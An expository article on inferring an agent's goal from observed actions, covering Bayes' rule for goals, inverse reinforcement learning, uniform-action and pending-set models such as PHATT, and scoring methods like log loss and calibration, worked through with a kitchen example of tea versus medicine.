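# Inferring an agent's goals from observed behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and uniform-action baselines

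## Inferring a goal from observed actions

Goal inference, which computer scientists usually call goal recognition, uses part of an agent's behaviour to estimate which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program, and the observer normally needs an estimate before the agent has finished. Psychologists study how people do this effortlessly in everyday life. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes it as working backwards from sparse observations of behaviour to its mental causes.

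A person walks into a kitchen either to make tea or to take medicine. A helper, perhaps a household robot, sees only that the person takes a cup from the cupboard. The cup fits both goals, since it can hold tea or the water for swallowing a tablet. Someone making tea could also have started by filling the kettle or fetching the tea, and someone taking medicine could have started by opening the pill box. The helper could help by switching on the kettle in the first case or bringing the pill box in the second. To choose between these, it needs to estimate how probable each goal is, given that the person took a cup.

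A helper should sometimes ask what a person wants, but there are good reasons for it to infer the goal from the person's actions instead. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, start from the example of a service robot that fetches utensils for a person in a kitchen without interrupting the work or demanding instructions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, point out that a disability can make it hard to state a goal, that the person may be in the middle of another conversation, and that even a request for oatmeal leaves open the milk, the toppings and the order of the steps. A robot that asked about all of this would leave the person with much of the work. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, connect the task to AI alignment because a system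 cannot serve human intentions that it has failed to identify.

An assistant that knows how probable each goal is must still decide how to help. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) formalised the problem of helping an agent whose actions are visible but whose goal is hidden. They proved that, even when the outcome of every action is certain, choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem.

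### The kitchen as a Markov decision process

To calculate anything, the observer needs a description of the kitchen and what can happen in it, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what comes next, such as where the person stands, whether the cup is in the cupboard or in the hand, and whether the kettle has water in it. An *action* is something the person can do in a state. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, a person who takes a cup nearly always ends up holding it, but occasionally drops and breaks it. The *reward* is a number that expresses how good a state or an action is for the agent, and is negative if it is bad. The definition in Arora and Doshi (2021), *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, adds a discount factor between 0 and 1, which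 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Golf may be a clearer example than a kitchen. In Baker and colleagues' description, the state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition model represents the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and each stroke has a cost of 1.

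A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning starts with a reward, which describes what the agent wants, and derives a policy the agent should follow. Goal inference works in the opposite direction, from a policy to a reward.

The reward specifies the *candidate goal*. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, every step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal. Amado and colleagues treat candidate goals as a set of MDPs with the same transitions and different rewards. So the tea kitchen and the medicine kitchen are the same room with the same physical possibilities, and they differ only in what counts as success. The formal definition in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) also requires the candidate goals to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. This condition is stricter than it looks, because the person might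 want both tea and a tablet, or might be about to water a plant.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, often labelled with the agent's goal. One example is a log of the person coming in and making tea last Tuesday morning.

### Bayes' rule for goals

The observer begins with a goal prior, the probability of each goal before any action, and wants the goal posterior, the probability of each goal after the actions. Bayes' rule connects the two:

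P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, goal)

Here a₁ is the first action, s₁ is the state in which the agent took it, and so on. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Each factor P(a | s, goal) is an *action likelihood*, the probability that a model's policy for that goal gives to the observed action.

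Multiplying the factors like this assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the present state and the goal, and that the goal stays the same. Ghose and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the action probabilities also depend on the history of the interaction. Baker and colleagues relax the second in one model, which lets the agent change its goal after any action, because a fixed goal makes some ordinary behaviour hard to explain. If a woman walking down a street suddenly turns and runs the other way, a model with one fixed destination can only treat the turn as noise.

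The transition model is missing from the formula, which may seem odd. The probability of the whole sequence does include the chance that each action led to the state that followed it. That chance is the same whatever the person wants, so it cancels when the observer divides by the sum. (It comes back in methods that assume rational planning, since a planner has to know what its actions will do.)

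Context enters through the prior. If the tablets are due at eight and it is eight, medicine deserves a higher prior. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, give the example of a space station where a drop in the oxygen level makes it more likely that the operator will adopt the goal of raising it. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a prior inversely proportional to the cost of the shortest plan for each goal, so nearby goals start with a higher probability. Most researchers make the goals equally probable. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, complain that papers often leave it unclear whether the prior then stays fixed or changes with every observation. The right choice depends on which actions the likelihood covers. If it covers only the latest action, the old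 posterior has to serve as the new prior, or the earlier evidence is lost. The observer has to keep the original prior when the likelihood covers the whole sequence so far, to avoid counting the early actions twice.

### Only the ratio matters

With two goals, one can divide the formula for tea by the formula for medicine:

P(tea | actions) / P(medicine | actions) = P(tea) / P(medicine) × the product, over all observed actions, of P(a | s, tea) / P(a | s, medicine)

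The prior odds are on the right, and behaviour changes the observer's odds only through the likelihood ratios. An action with probability 0.9 under both goals gives no evidence about the goal, and neither does a surprising action with probability 0.009 under both. Taking the cup first is therefore evidence about the errand only to the extent that people do so more often on one errand than on the other.

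A model can be badly wrong about how people behave in kitchens and still produce the right posterior, provided that its probabilities for the observed actions are off by the same factor under every goal. Even a model that predicts most actions very accurately can mislead if its few errors fall on one goal only. In the extreme case, if the model assigns an action zero probability under "medicine", a single observation of that action eliminates medicine, and no later evidence can restore it.

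It is hard to infer a cook's goal from actions that many dishes share. Baker and colleagues mention a line cook who fetches two eggs, which is a step towards both a frittata and a soufflé, and Ghose and colleagues note that much of the work for pancakes is also work for muffins. To measure how informative the next action could be in a given state, Ghose and colleagues compute the distance between the action distributions for each pair of goals and add up the distances. If the total is zero, no next action can change the posterior. They call a state with a large total a Critical Decision Point. Their robot chooses its own actions partly to bring the person to such a point early, whereas a helper that only watches has to wait for one.

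The likelihood ratios, and therefore the inferred goal, depend on the model of the agent. Elhadad and colleagues illustrate this with a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. The observer sees the person walk east. Each destination has two equally short routes, one of which starts east, so a model of efficient walkers gives that first move a probability of one half under each goal. The ratio is 1, and the move favours neither goal. But this person likes to reach the grocery store through a park to the north. If, for illustration, only one grocery trip in ten starts east, the ratio becomes 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in favour of the workplace, which with equal priors has a probability of five sixths. The two calculations differ only in the action likelihood, which is also the main difference between methods of goal inference.

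Bayes' rule also cannot show that the agent's true goal is missing from the observer's list, whatever likelihood is used. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey a more general version of the update, in which the observer compares complete models of an agent's behaviour by how well each predicted its actions. They warn that if the true behaviour is not among the models, the predictions can be wrong and the probabilities cannot reveal the omission. For example, if the person in the kitchen has come to water a plant, the helper's probabilities for tea and medicine will still add up to one.

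### Neighbouring problems

Researchers use the terms for goal inference inconsistently. The *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026), from a conference tutorial on plan, activity and intent recognition, list at least three distinct problems that researchers have called plan recognition. Masters and Vered note that several papers use "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably, and they argue against doing so. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, distinguish the terms by their inputs and outputs. The table follows their distinctions and adds inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as Arora and Doshi define it.

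| Problem | Takes in | Puts out | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor data, such as video | A label for what the agent is doing now | "Taking a cup" |
| Goal recognition | A sequence of actions and, usually, a list of candidate goals | The goal that best explains the actions, or a probability for each goal | Tea or medicine |
| Plan recognition | A sequence of actions, often with a library of known plans | The goal together with the steps already done and still to come | Cup, then kettle, then tea |
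| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and, in the classical form, the transition model | A reward function that would explain the behaviour | How much the person values hot tea against a shorter walk |

Activity recognition often supplies the input for the other two kinds of recognition. For example, one program turns camera images into action labels, and a second turns the labels into goal probabilities. Whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on the point of view. In an example from Van-Horenbeke and Peer, going to the bakery is an action for someone who wants bread and a goal for someone who is just leaving the house. Likewise, taking a cup is a goal when the actions considered are movements of the arm muscles.

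Goal inference also depends on whether the agent is trying to be understood. In keyhole recognition, the observer simply watches an agent going about its business, while in intended recognition the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand. Goldman and colleagues designed their model for keyhole recognition, which also covers the example of the person with the cup.

Unlike the other methods, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is typically done before the helper enters the kitchen. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also identified its central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. The usual argument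 for learning a reward anyway is that it transfers to new situations better than a policy does. If someone moves the cupboard, a record of which way the person used to turn is useless, but the person still likes tea. Imitation learning instead aims for a policy that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour, and it can use a reward function or do without one.

To turn the reward functions learned by IRL into a probability that the agent's goal is "tea", the observer has to derive a policy from the reward for each goal and use that policy to calculate the action likelihoods.

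### Four sources of the action likelihood

The observer can obtain the likelihood in four ways. The first is the uniform-action model, which makes every action in a stated set equally probable, as Goldman and colleagues did for all the actions that an agent's plans allow at a given moment. The second is to assume rationality, so that actions are more probable under the goals they serve better. Baker and colleagues did this with a parameter for how strictly the agent sticks to the best action. The third is to learn a reward from demonstrations and derive the probabilities from it, for instance with maximum entropy IRL, which favours behaviour with higher reward and otherwise leaves it as random as the data allow. The fourth is to learn a policy for each goal directly from demonstrations of that goal, without learning a reward, as Elhadad and colleagues did. The first two methods need no demonstrations,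 but somebody has to specify which actions are possible, or the actions' effects and penalties. The last two replace part of that knowledge with records of behaviour, so in the kitchen somebody must already have watched the person make tea and take medicine.

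## What a uniform-action model assumes and what it can still infer

A uniform-action model can reveal something about the agent's goal only if its list of equally probable actions differs between goals. The word "uniform" does not specify whether the list differs, and it also describes two other assumptions that do not concern the choice of actions.

### Four meanings of "uniform"

Suppose the person in the kitchen can do four things next: open the cupboard, fill the kettle, open the tea tin or open the pill box. Tea and medicine each have a prior of 50%, and the person opens the cupboard.

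An *all-actions model* gives every available action the same probability whatever the goal. Opening the cupboard has a probability of 1/4 under tea and 1/4 under medicine, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and both goals stay at 50%. They would stay there even if the person opened the pill box and swallowed a tablet. Since none of the probabilities depends on the goal, no sequence of actions can ever move the posterior. (Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely, reduces to this model when its parameter beta is zero.)

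A *goal-serving model* spreads the probability equally over only those actions that serve the goal. Three of the four serve tea: the cupboard, where the cups are, the kettle and the tea tin. Two serve medicine: the cupboard, for a cup of water, and the pill box. Opening the cupboard now has a probability of 1/3 under tea and 1/2 under medicine, which gives medicine a posterior of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%

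Medicine becomes more probable because it leaves the person fewer alternatives. If the person opened the pill box instead, the model would give that action a probability of 1/2 under medicine and zero under tea, so the probability of medicine would rise to 100%.

A *uniform prior* makes all goals equally probable before any action, and an observer can use any action model with or without one. For example, if only one visit in four is for medicine, opening the cupboard raises the probability of medicine from 25% to 33% in the goal-serving model and leaves it at 25% in the all-actions model. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, object that the usual uniform prior assumes the observer will meet each agent only once. They estimated the prior from repeated episodes by counting how often their program correctly recognised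 each goal. In one block-stacking test, there were 20 candidate goals on average and the agent pursued its favourite half the time. When the observer saw 30% of the actions, the estimated prior raised accuracy from 39% to 84%.

When the observer saw every action, the estimated prior lowered accuracy from 100% to 66%. With equal priors, the program often left goals tied for first place, and Gusmão and colleagues counted a tie as correct if it included the true goal. The estimated prior broke these ties, apparently in favour of the wrong goal about a third of the time.

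A *constant predictor* gives every goal the same posterior, regardless of the prior or the observed actions. It is easy to confuse with the all-actions model because the two give identical answers when the priors are equal. Some accuracy measures also give it misleadingly high scores. Harman, Chintamani and Simoens, in *Action trees for scalable goal recognition in robotic applications*, tested two recognisers on a kitchen benchmark with three goals (breakfast, a packed lunch and dinner). After 10% of the actions, one recogniser returned all three goals in every problem, as a constant predictor would, and scored 100% because the true goal was always among them. Their own program returned a single goal and was right 80% of the time.

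The table gives the probability of medicine under each assumption.

| What is equal | Prior 50%, person opens cupboard | Prior 50%, person opens pill box | Prior 25%, person opens cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every available action | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of every action that serves the goal | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| Prior of every goal | Depends on the action model | Depends on the action model | Does not apply |
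| Posterior of every goal, always | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### What the goal-serving model leaves out

Now suppose the observer has demonstrations of 20 tea visits and 20 medicine visits. The person began by opening the cupboard in 2 of the tea visits and 12 of the medicine visits. If the observer uses these frequencies as likelihoods (ignoring the smoothing that such small counts usually need), the posterior for medicine is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

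The cupboard suggests medicine here under both the goal-serving model and the demonstrations, but this agreement is luck. If the counts had been reversed, the probability of medicine would have been 14% based on the demonstrations and still 60% under the goal-serving model. An answer of 86% is not better than 60% just because it is more confident, so researchers score such predictions against the goals that people turn out to have.

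The goal-serving model's results also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the actions. If the pill box has a lid for each day of the week and the modeller lists each lid separately, eight actions serve the medicine goal instead of two. The probability of opening the cupboard if the goal is medicine is then 1/8, and the posterior probability of medicine falls from 60% to 27%, although nothing about the person or the kitchen has changed.

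A program by Harman and colleagues had a related problem. It initially gives every action a 0.5 probability of appearing in the person's plan, then sets that probability to 1 when the person performs the action. Changing the starting value made little difference, but how the program combined the probabilities mattered more. Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps strongly favoured short plans, so the researchers averaged them instead.

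### PHATT and the pending set

Recognisers that work from a plan library use the goal-serving model. A plan library lists one or more methods for achieving each goal, the steps of each method, and any order in which the steps must happen. In the execution model of Goldman and colleagues, the agent first chooses its goals and a method for each. It then has a *pending set*, which contains every action that its plans still need and whose required predecessors it has completed. The agent performs one of these actions, which removes that action from the set and adds any that it has made possible, and then picks again. Goldman and colleagues "simply assume that all of the pending actions are equally likely".

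Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman developed this model into an algorithm called PHATT. It generates every possible explanation of the observed actions, where an explanation is a set of goals with a partly completed plan for each. Maraist, Geib and Goldman, in *On plan recognition and parsing*, give the probability calculation for a faster successor, Yappr, and describe it as very similar to PHATT's:

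P(explanation and observations) = product of the goal priors × product, over all observed actions, of P(method choices) / number of options at that step

The model also assumes that the methods for a goal are equally probable. To find the posterior for a goal, the program adds up the probabilities of the explanations that contain it and divides by the total for all explanations. A patent application by Geib (2007), *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, lists the same quantities: the priors, the number of alternative courses of action and the number of elements in the pending set.

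In the kitchen example, the pending set has three actions if the person wants tea and two if they want medicine. If the person has exactly one of these goals, the probability of medicine is 60%, as before. PHATT also allows for the person wanting both, in which case the pending set contains all four actions and opening the cupboard has a probability of 1/4. If each goal has an independent prior of one half, the probability is 69% for medicine and 54% for tea. These add up to more than 100% because the person can have both goals.

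An agent with several goals also makes the counting harder. The model assumes that the agent chose all its goals before it started. When an action reveals another goal, the program has to enlarge the earlier pending sets, because the agent could have started on that goal sooner.

### Evidence from actions that have not happened

A recogniser with a pending set can learn from what the agent leaves undone. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, the operator of a space station opens a panel and starts a generator. These steps complete a plan for more electrical power and begin a plan for more oxygen, which still requires starting the oxygen generator. At this point each goal has a probability of 0.64. The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, which serves an unrelated third goal. Because the operator did this instead of starting the oxygen generator, the probability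 of the power goal rises to 0.83 and that of the oxygen goal falls to 0.31.

This follows from the pending sets. If the operator wanted only power, the power plan is complete and checking the temperature is the only action left. If the operator wanted only oxygen, starting the oxygen generator is also pending, so the operator had a one-in-two chance of checking the temperature instead. The same happens at the thermostat, so the odds of power alone against oxygen alone double twice, from 1 to 4. The published probabilities imply the same ratio once the cases in which the operator wants both are separated out. An all-actions model cannot support this inference because it does not track what each goal still requires.

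A helper that acts as well as watches must distinguish its own steps from the agent's. For example, a robot that fills the kettle should not treat the full kettle as evidence that the person wants tea. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, an action fits two goals, and each then has a probability of 0.67. If the agent next performs a step that serves only one of them, that goal becomes certain and the other falls to 0.33. If the helper performs that step instead, both goals stay at 0.67, though the agent's pending set changes because the step is now complete.

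If the agent is assumed to choose uniformly among its options, a program can evaluate each explanation quickly by counting those options, but listing the explanations can still be slow. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, compared two plan recognition programs, PHATT and Yappr, on artificial libraries with 100 goals, giving them nine observed actions at a time. When the library fixed the order of all the steps, PHATT took 41 milliseconds on average and Yappr took 7. When the library left the order completely open, Yappr needed almost 16 seconds and PHATT did not finish within several minutes.

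### Computational state space models

Somebody has to write the plan library, and it may not contain the way a particular person makes tea. *Computational state space models* replace the library's recipes with rules for single actions. Each rule has preconditions, which must hold before a person can perform the action, and effects, which hold afterwards. For instance, filling the kettle requires it to be at the tap and leaves it full. A program uses these rules to work out which sequences of actions are possible.

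Yordanova, Whitehouse and colleagues (2017), in *What's cooking and Why?*, applied the method to 15 unscripted recordings from a real kitchen fitted with sensors for such things as motion, cupboard doors, water and electricity. Their general model had 92 specific actions, 450,144 states and almost 22 million valid plans, far more than anyone could write into a plan library. The program uses Bayesian filtering. At each moment, it predicts how the person's goal, action and surroundings may have changed, then adjusts the probabilities to fit the latest sensor readings.

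In these models, a separate component makes some executable actions more likely than others. Yordanova and colleagues describe it as using heuristics such as the distance to the goal. Some component of this kind is necessary because preconditions determine which actions are possible, not which would serve a goal. Anyone who can reach a closed pill box can open it, even if they only want tea. If the preconditions are the same for every goal, choosing uniformly among the executable actions gives the all-actions model, in which the choice of action is no evidence about the goal. A goal-distance heuristic makes the choice evidence by favouring actions that bring the person closer to the goal, which is already a simple form of rational planning.

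The program had to distinguish 13 meals and drinks. With a sensor model trained on a single recording, a decision tree identified the current type of action with only 39% accuracy. The full program still recognised the meal about as well with this sensor model as with one trained on all 15 recordings. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few recordings, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Yordanova and colleagues ran no other goal recogniser on the same data, so we cannot tell from their results how much the action-choice component contributed.

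### Why researchers accept equal choice

The model of Goldman and colleagues needs probabilities for adopting each goal, choosing a method and choosing a pending action. Assuming that the agent is equally likely to choose any available method or pending action fixes the last two without behavioural data, so the modeller only has to supply the goal priors. By contrast, a complete table of learned action probabilities would need an entry for every executable action in every state under every goal. Fifteen recordings are far too few to fill such a table for a kitchen with 450,144 states.

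Maraist and colleagues chose uniform distributions because they are simple and require little computation, and they add that the approach also allows more complex ones. Goldman and colleagues suggest one in which an action becomes exponentially more likely the longer it has been pending. Inaction would then be stronger evidence, because an agent who keeps putting off an increasingly likely step probably does not intend to take it.

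### Habits, preferred orders and mistakes

Studies of people at home support one part of the pending-set model and undermine another. Dominici, Fréjus and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a System Architecture for Recognizing Domestic Activity*, reviewed such studies and then proposed PHATT for a smart home. Activities like cooking and putting children to bed recur, but at different times and in different orders, and people often interrupt one task for another. A pending set allows for both the varying order and the interruptions, which a recogniser built around one fixed sequence would handle badly. But Dominici and colleagues also conclude that domestic activity never follows a pre-established, hierarchical plan, and a plan library is made up of such plans.

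The order of a person's actions can vary and still be far from random. In the kitchen demonstrations, the person opened the cupboard first on only one tea visit in ten, perhaps because filling the kettle first saves time. A plan library with equal choice cannot represent this preference. If the modeller leaves the order open, opening the cupboard first has a probability of 1/3 under tea, more than three times too high. If the modeller requires the kettle to come first, that probability is zero, and the program rules out tea on the one visit in ten when the person starts with the cupboard.

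Habits also distort the evidence from inaction. If someone always takes their tablet last, after the washing-up, they will seem less and less likely to take it as they do their other tasks.

The most serious inference errors occur when the agent makes a mistake. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model in which the agent's choices are fully predictable cannot account for the mistakes that people often make, and they regard models with random choice as more robust. A goal-serving model allows random choice, but only among the actions listed for each goal. If someone who wants tea opens the pill box by mistake, the probability of tea drops to zero and stays there. The program Yappr discards any explanation that does not fit the latest observation.

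Researchers have reduced the number of zero probabilities in several ways. Goldman and colleagues let the agent perform some actions for their own sake. In their space station example, checking the temperature is a step towards raising it. If the library contains no other reason to check, a single glance makes it certain under the model that the operator wants more heat. But operators often look at readings when they have nothing else to do, and once the model includes idle glances, the two explanations have the same relative probabilities after a glance as before it. Geib and colleagues extend the idea to plans that are missing from the library by letting any single action be a goal of its own. Explanations that use these single-action goals are then possible, but less likely than explanations with fewer goals.

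Zeros can also arise because the observer has missed an action. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) consider a hacker who hides some actions. If the observer sees a break-in without the reconnaissance that must come before it, their program infers that the reconnaissance happened unseen. The same reasoning would help if a kitchen camera had missed the person filling the kettle.

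Gusmão and colleagues avoid assigning zero likelihood to observations that include stray actions by using landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. They treat a goal's landmarks as equally probable, so the likelihood of the observations is the fraction of the landmarks that the agent has reached. Opening the wrong box does not reduce that fraction.

A modeller can also mix the two uniform-action models. Suppose the person chooses among the actions that serve the goal 95% of the time and among all four available actions the other 5%. Opening the pill box then has a probability of 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125 under tea, compared with 0.4875 under medicine. The probability of medicine rises to 97.5%, but tea is still possible. If three actions serve tea and four are available each time, filling the kettle next raises the probability of tea to 40%, and then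 opening the tea tin raises it to 95%. The 5% is a guess about how often people slip, and the modeller cannot check it without demonstrations.

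## How the gain over a uniform baseline is measured

After the person opened the cupboard, the all-actions model assigned medicine a probability of 50%, the goal-serving model 60% and the learned frequencies 86%. To compare the models, a researcher needs visits on which the person's goal later became known. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true goal, measured in nats, and lower is better. If the person wanted medicine, the three losses are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.15, respectively.

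If the person wanted tea, the order reverses and the scores are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.95. A single visit is therefore weak evidence, and researchers average over many. If six out of seven future visits that begin at the cupboard are for medicine, as in the demonstrations, the averages are 0.69, 0.57 and 0.41. The learned model still scores best, but its lead over the all-actions model is 0.28 nats, about half its lead on the medicine visit alone.

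### Scoring probabilities

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Log loss is strictly proper, but a simpler measure, the mean probability given to the true goal, is not. Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this simpler measure to score predictions of where a person wearing a camera was heading. In the kitchen, a forecaster who honestly reports six sevenths averages 0.76 on it, but one who exaggerates to 100% averages 0.86. Under log loss, the penalty for exaggerating is infinite on the one visit in seven that is for tea.

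The goal-serving model has the same infinite loss when someone who wants tea opens the pill box by mistake. With the 5% allowance for slips, tea still has a probability of 2.5%, so the loss is large but finite, at 3.7 nats.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a program that makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven right. Real predictions vary in confidence, so researchers group those with similar confidence and plot the share that were correct in each group. When there are more than two goals, the most common test uses only the highest probability. The strictest test requires the probabilities for all the goals to be right at once. Lane points out that this can matter for safety when the best action depends on an unlikely outcome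 with severe consequences. For example, a helper that is 90% sure the goal is tea may still need to know whether the other 10% includes a second dose of a tablet.

Calibration alone does not make a prediction useful. If tea and medicine are equally common goals, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone choose between them. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A sharp forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes.

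### Scoring a single guess

Many recognisers return a goal, or several tied goals, without probabilities. *Accuracy* is usually the share of cases in which the recogniser gets the goal right, although Amado and colleagues note that papers define it differently. Because ties can inflate accuracy, *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) also reports the *spread*, the average number of goals returned, and the *positive predictive value*, the share of returned goals that are correct. A recogniser that scores 100% by always returning breakfast, packed lunch and dinner would have a spread of 3 and a positive predictive value of one third.

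Accuracy also hides failures on rare goals. Suppose 75 of 100 visits are for tea and 25 are for medicine, and a program always answers "tea". Its accuracy is 75%. *Recall* is the share of a goal's visits that the program labels correctly, which is 100% for tea and zero for medicine. *Precision* is the share of the program's answers for a goal that are correct, which is 75% for tea and, by convention, zero for medicine because the program never gives that answer. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.86 for tea and zero for medicine. A *macro* average gives each goal the same weight, so the macro F1 is 0.43, which is lower than the 0.47 or so that tossing a coin would give.

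Even a macro average can be fairly high when a recogniser fails completely on one goal. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) compared three recognisers on agents gathering food in Minecraft. One had a macro F1 of 0.73 but an F1 of zero for the goal of obtaining a cake.

The table gives the scores of a uniform posterior over K equally common goals, with ties broken at random. In the row for actions, the baseline chooses uniformly from a set A, so its log loss is ln |A| nats per action.

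| Measure | Chance score | In the kitchen (two goals, four actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/K | 50% |
| Macro precision, recall and F1 | About 1/K | 0.5 |
| Mean probability of the true goal | 1/K | 0.5 |
| Log loss on the goal | ln K | 0.69 |
| Log loss on each action | ln of the number of actions | 1.39 |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two goals, but it is far better than chance with the 13 meals and drinks of Yordanova and colleagues, where a uniform guess has an accuracy of 8% and a log loss of 2.56 nats. In Rhinehart and Kitani's experiments, the chance score changes during the test because their program adds goals to its list as it discovers them. A confident model can do much worse than a uniform posterior, although Rhinehart and Kitani describe the uniform posterior as the worst case. When the person at the cupboard wants tea, the learned frequencies have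 a log loss of 1.95 nats, nearly three times the chance score.

Weather forecasters put different problems on one scale with a *skill score*, which is 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. With the uniform posterior as the reference, the average losses above correspond to skill scores of 0.18 for the goal-serving model and 0.41 for the learned frequencies. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. They also say that scores can be compared directly only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, since some situations are harder to predict than others.

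### Predicting actions and predicting goals

A model can predict actions much better than the uniform model and be no better at predicting goals. Suppose a habit model has learned that this person opens the cupboard first on 70% of visits, whatever their goal. When the person does so, the habit model's log loss on the action is 0.36 nats, compared with 1.39 for a uniform choice among four actions. But the habit model assigns the action the same probability under both goals, so the posterior stays at 50% and the log loss on the goal stays at 0.69 nats.

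Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows why:

loss on the goal = −ln P(true goal) − ln P(action | true goal) + ln P(action)

P(action) is the model's average probability for the action over all goals, weighted by the prior. A better prediction of the action under the true goal helps only if the probability it assigns exceeds this average. For the habit model, the sum is 0.69 + 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.69. The learned frequencies give the cupboard a probability of 60% when the goal is medicine and 35% on average, so their sum is 0.69 + 0.51 − 1.05 = 0.15. They are worse than the habit model at predicting this action but far better at predicting the goal.

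A model can even predict actions worse than the uniform model and still infer the goal well. Suppose it gives the cupboard a probability of 6% if the goal is medicine and 1% if the goal is tea. When the goal is medicine, its loss on the action is 2.81 nats, about twice the uniform model's, but its posterior for medicine is also 86%.

This matters for training as well as testing. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, note that designers usually fit a model of behaviour to make the recorded movements probable, then apply Bayes' rule to infer the goal. This would be harmless if the likelihoods were perfect, but likelihoods estimated from a few noisy recordings can produce poor goal predictions, so they trained their model to make the true goal probable instead. Reporting only how well a model predicts the next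 action therefore does not show that it infers goals.

### How early the prediction comes

Researchers usually replay a recorded sequence, stop it at several points and plot the score against the fraction observed. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared benchmark because differing test procedures made fair comparison difficult. The benchmark tests recognisers on 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of each sequence, using both opening stretches and random selections of steps. Only the opening stretches test early prediction, because a random half of the steps in a medicine visit may well include the person opening the pill box.

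Which method is more accurate can depend on how much of the behaviour has been observed. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares two recognisers in a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals. The new one is a goal-serving model that also considers how surprising the observations are under each goal. The older one returns the goal that takes the least effort to reach by a plan that fits the observations. After 20% of the actions, the new recogniser identified the right meal in 10.5% of cases and the older one in 6.0%. After 80%, the older one was right in 91.5% of cases and the new one in 80.3%. Both early figures are many times the chance score of less than 0.1%, but they are still too low to act on.

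A helper cannot find its position on such a curve because it does not know what fraction of the task it has observed. Three actions are 60% of making tea in five steps but 30% of making breakfast in ten, so the helper would need to know the goal to calculate the fraction. If its sensors miss some actions, it also does not know how many the person has performed, though Zhang and colleagues note that many studies implicitly assume it does. Their program instead uses a *progress prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible number of completed actions, and adds up the results. A helper in a kitchen therefore cannot follow a rule such as "help once 60% of the task is over", although the rule is easy to test on recordings.

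Predictions are more useful to a helper when they come early. Once the person has filled the kettle and switched it on, the robot can easily infer that they are making tea, but it is too late to help with either step. In a pointing task that Gaurav and Ziebart used, guessing the nearest target was always right once the hand had covered 80% of its path. An average over the whole path would give a method credit for these easy cases. Waiting has some value, though, because a robot that acts on weak evidence may help with the wrong task. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco study the same trade-off for a defender who must work out which target an attacker is heading for while there is still time to protect it.

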